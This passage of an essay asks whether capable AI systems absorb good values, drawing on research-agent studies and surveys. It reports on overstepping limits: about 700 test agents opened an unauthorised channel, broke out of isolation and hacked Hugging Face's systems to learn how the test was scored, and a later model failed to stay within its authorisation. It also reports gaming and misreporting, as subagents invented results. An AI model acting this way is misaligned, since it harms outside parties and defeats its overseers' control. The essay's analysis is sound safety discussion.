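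Many of the papers are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved problems well but had a similar defect, mixing languages in its reasoning. A proof can be correct without helping anyone understand why its result is true, and an author who cared about readers would probably write differently.

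These results are strong evidence that a machine can do original mathematics without anyone first giving it a body, a childhood or a fear of death, but weaker evidence about values in general. OpenAI hasn't named the model or published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much the model depended on human judgement. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier-Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Caution is also warranted because an earlier claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems was false. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of the list had missed.

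### Who chooses the questions

Deutsch wants a general intelligence to explain why it picked its problem, but it is unclear whether the model behind the mathematics results picked its own. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself, because these were too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

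OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. When OpenAI categorized the work its researchers gave to coding agents, high-level planning made up a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

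The agents also needed help with their tasks. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This figure is approximate because OpenAI used another AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded.

None of this shows that the agents couldn't choose research problems. A company might keep such decisions for its staff because it doesn't trust the agents, because its researchers enjoy that part of the work, or because mistakes about priorities are expensive. To find out whether the agents can do it, someone has to give them an open question and let them work on it without direction.

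### Two papers and their reviewers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two questions from papers that human researchers had written but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

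Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. This surprised the team. Of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about it beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

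The reviewers gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled for something less ambitious. The agent working on changed data rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that its goal was impossible. One reviewer pointed out that a few failed attempts cannot show this.

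The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own internal reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats. A person who badly wanted to know the answer might have started again, especially with more than half the money unspent, so one might conclude that the agents failed because they didn't care.

A second experiment makes this explanation less convincing. Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about changed data to GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults. An agent that stops too early and one that spends too fast may both misjudge how much research can be done in six days. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn about working time from people, who cannot revise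 a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

The team members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to abandon an idea. Any of these might involve values, if scientific taste is a value, but none obviously requires kindness or a wish to survive. An agent might also learn better judgement from an automatic reviewer that could tell good research from bad. The agents' internal reviewer was right to reject their drafts, but there was no good paper to test it on, so nobody can tell whether it recognised quality or would have rejected anything. One of the outside AI reviewers was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts.

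Seven of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would select results to make their findings look stronger, but the agents gave up their more marketable claims and reported failures. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught this each time. So an agent can report its results fairly and still do poor research, and presumably a dishonest agent could do good research.

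The study is small, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and stronger models have appeared since.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents in that study broke some rules, such as a limit on the paper's length, apparently because they lost track of them. A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability.

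OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, appeared in August. METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

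After discovering the agents' part in the attack, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

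These events count against a simple version of the claim that capable systems absorb good values. Heylighen expects language models to learn what is acceptable from human writing, and nearly everyone who writes about breaking into a company's computers without permission treats it as wrong. The agents were presumably trained on a great deal of this writing, yet about 700 of them took part. Heylighen could reply that later training led them away from what they had learned from it, since he accepts that reinforcement learning can teach a system to exploit loopholes. That may be right, but it makes his argument less reassuring, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train all their strongest models.

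The other claim, that systems without biological drives will stay within their task, is ambiguous. If it means that such systems won't develop ambitions of their own, the incident hardly contradicts it. Nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that the agents were trying to survive or to rule anyone. They were looking for information about the scoring. But if the claim means that such systems will respect the limits of their task, the incident is a clear counterexample. Zador and LeCun's comparison with elephants is about dominance, and these agents did harm without seeking dominance. They sought information as a means to a good score, which is closer to what instrumental convergence predicts.

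### Reward, instructions or a bad test?

There are at least three ways to explain what the agents did, and they have different implications for the next model.

They may have learned to seek reward. A model trained over thousands of rounds in which a program scored its work could come to care about scores, much as Singh and colleagues' agent came to like opening boxes. METR's finding about the scoring fits this explanation especially well. If the explanation is correct, a more capable model trained in the same way might go to greater lengths to find out what earns a high score, and clearer instructions might not be enough to stop it.

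The agents may instead have followed their instructions too zealously. Agents in a test of hacking ability are presumably told to break into something, just as Apollo Research told its chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. An agent that treats such an order as its only purpose will see every other rule as an obstacle. In that case the agents poorly understood what their employers would have wanted, rather than having an unusual goal, and a model with more common sense might behave better.

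Or the test may have been at fault. It was supposed to keep OpenAI's agents isolated, but they could reach each other and a real company. People taking part in a security exercise might also attack an outside computer if they thought it belonged to the exercise. But most people who find an unlocked door don't go in, so a badly built test mainly explains how the agents were able to do this, not why they did it.

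All three explanations could be partly true. To separate them, researchers would need to repeat the test with one thing changed at a time: the same instructions with a model that had less reinforcement learning, the same model with explicit limits, and the same model with no score to discover. The incident has no such comparison group. The 700 agents also don't count as 700 separate pieces of evidence, because they exchanged messages and may have influenced one another. The other 500 or so may have stayed out because they recognised that the attack was wrong, or because they were busy with something else.

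The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence for the same reason. It shows that OpenAI considered the model too unreliable to release. But the news report has no figures for how often the model overstepped, or for how often a less capable model would have, so nobody can tell from this case whether greater ability made the problem worse.

### Do people expect a smarter machine to be kinder?

Many people expect intelligence and goodness to go together. Myers and Everett tested this expectation in nine preregistered studies, recording their plans before collecting data. They report a total of 3,895 participants, most of them British.

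Several of the studies used a before-and-after design. In one, participants read that experts had found either an AI named OmegaAI or a man named Tom to have very low intelligence. They rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI or the man to be. Then they read that a breakthrough, in machine learning for OmegaAI or in medicine for Tom, had quickly raised that character's intelligence to a superhuman level. The text included no other change, and participants then gave the same ratings again.

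Myers and Everett also defined intelligence for participants as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards, which is almost Bostrom's definition. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing the norms people follow, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. A machine that becomes better at everything will probably get better at predicting what people call wrong, so it would be reasonable to expect its moral competence to rise, but the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect the same of its moral motivation.

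Participants rated OmegaAI's moral motivation about 1.75 points higher after the breakthrough than before, on a seven-point scale, and its trustworthiness about 2 points higher. In another study, Myers and Everett asked directly how much the breakthrough would change each quality. The table gives the effect sizes, which are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Quality | AI, rated before and after | Human, rated before and after | AI, asked directly | Human, asked directly |
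|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.07 would mean that about 86 per cent of people raised their rating. The effect of 0.12 on trust in Tom is small enough to be due to chance. So people who learned that a man had become brilliant expected him to be somewhat better motivated but didn't trust him more. They did trust a brilliant machine much more than a stupid one.

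The results for danger are inconsistent. People rated the AI as slightly less dangerous after the breakthrough, but when asked directly, they said the breakthrough would make it more dangerous. In two other studies, describing an AI as more intelligent had no clear effect on how dangerous it seemed. Myers and Everett suggest that people expect a more intelligent machine to be more capable of harm but less inclined to cause it. People can therefore trust a machine and still think it dangerous.

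The effect also appeared when each participant read about only one agent, either very intelligent or very unintelligent. It therefore can't be explained entirely by participants rating the same machine twice and guessing that the researchers expected a change. The comparisons in the table all start from a machine of very low intelligence, which participants might reasonably think is too simple to have any motives, good or bad. But in two pilot studies, Myers and Everett started with an AI comparable to current models, and participants still rated it as more moral after a breakthrough had made it more intelligent. Those two studies did not ask about moral motivation separately, so some participants may have meant only that the AI would understand morality better.

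Participants also judged an agent more intelligent when they read that it had become more moral, and this effect was larger than the effect of greater intelligence on judged morality. Mitchell's view that good sense is part of intelligence may therefore be close to what many people assume.

Surveys like these measure what people believe, so they are not evidence that intelligent machines are kind. The belief that they are could still affect what happens. Myers and Everett think safety training is the main reason today's more capable models behave as well as they do, and they worry that people who expect kindness to come with intelligence will see less need to pay for that training.
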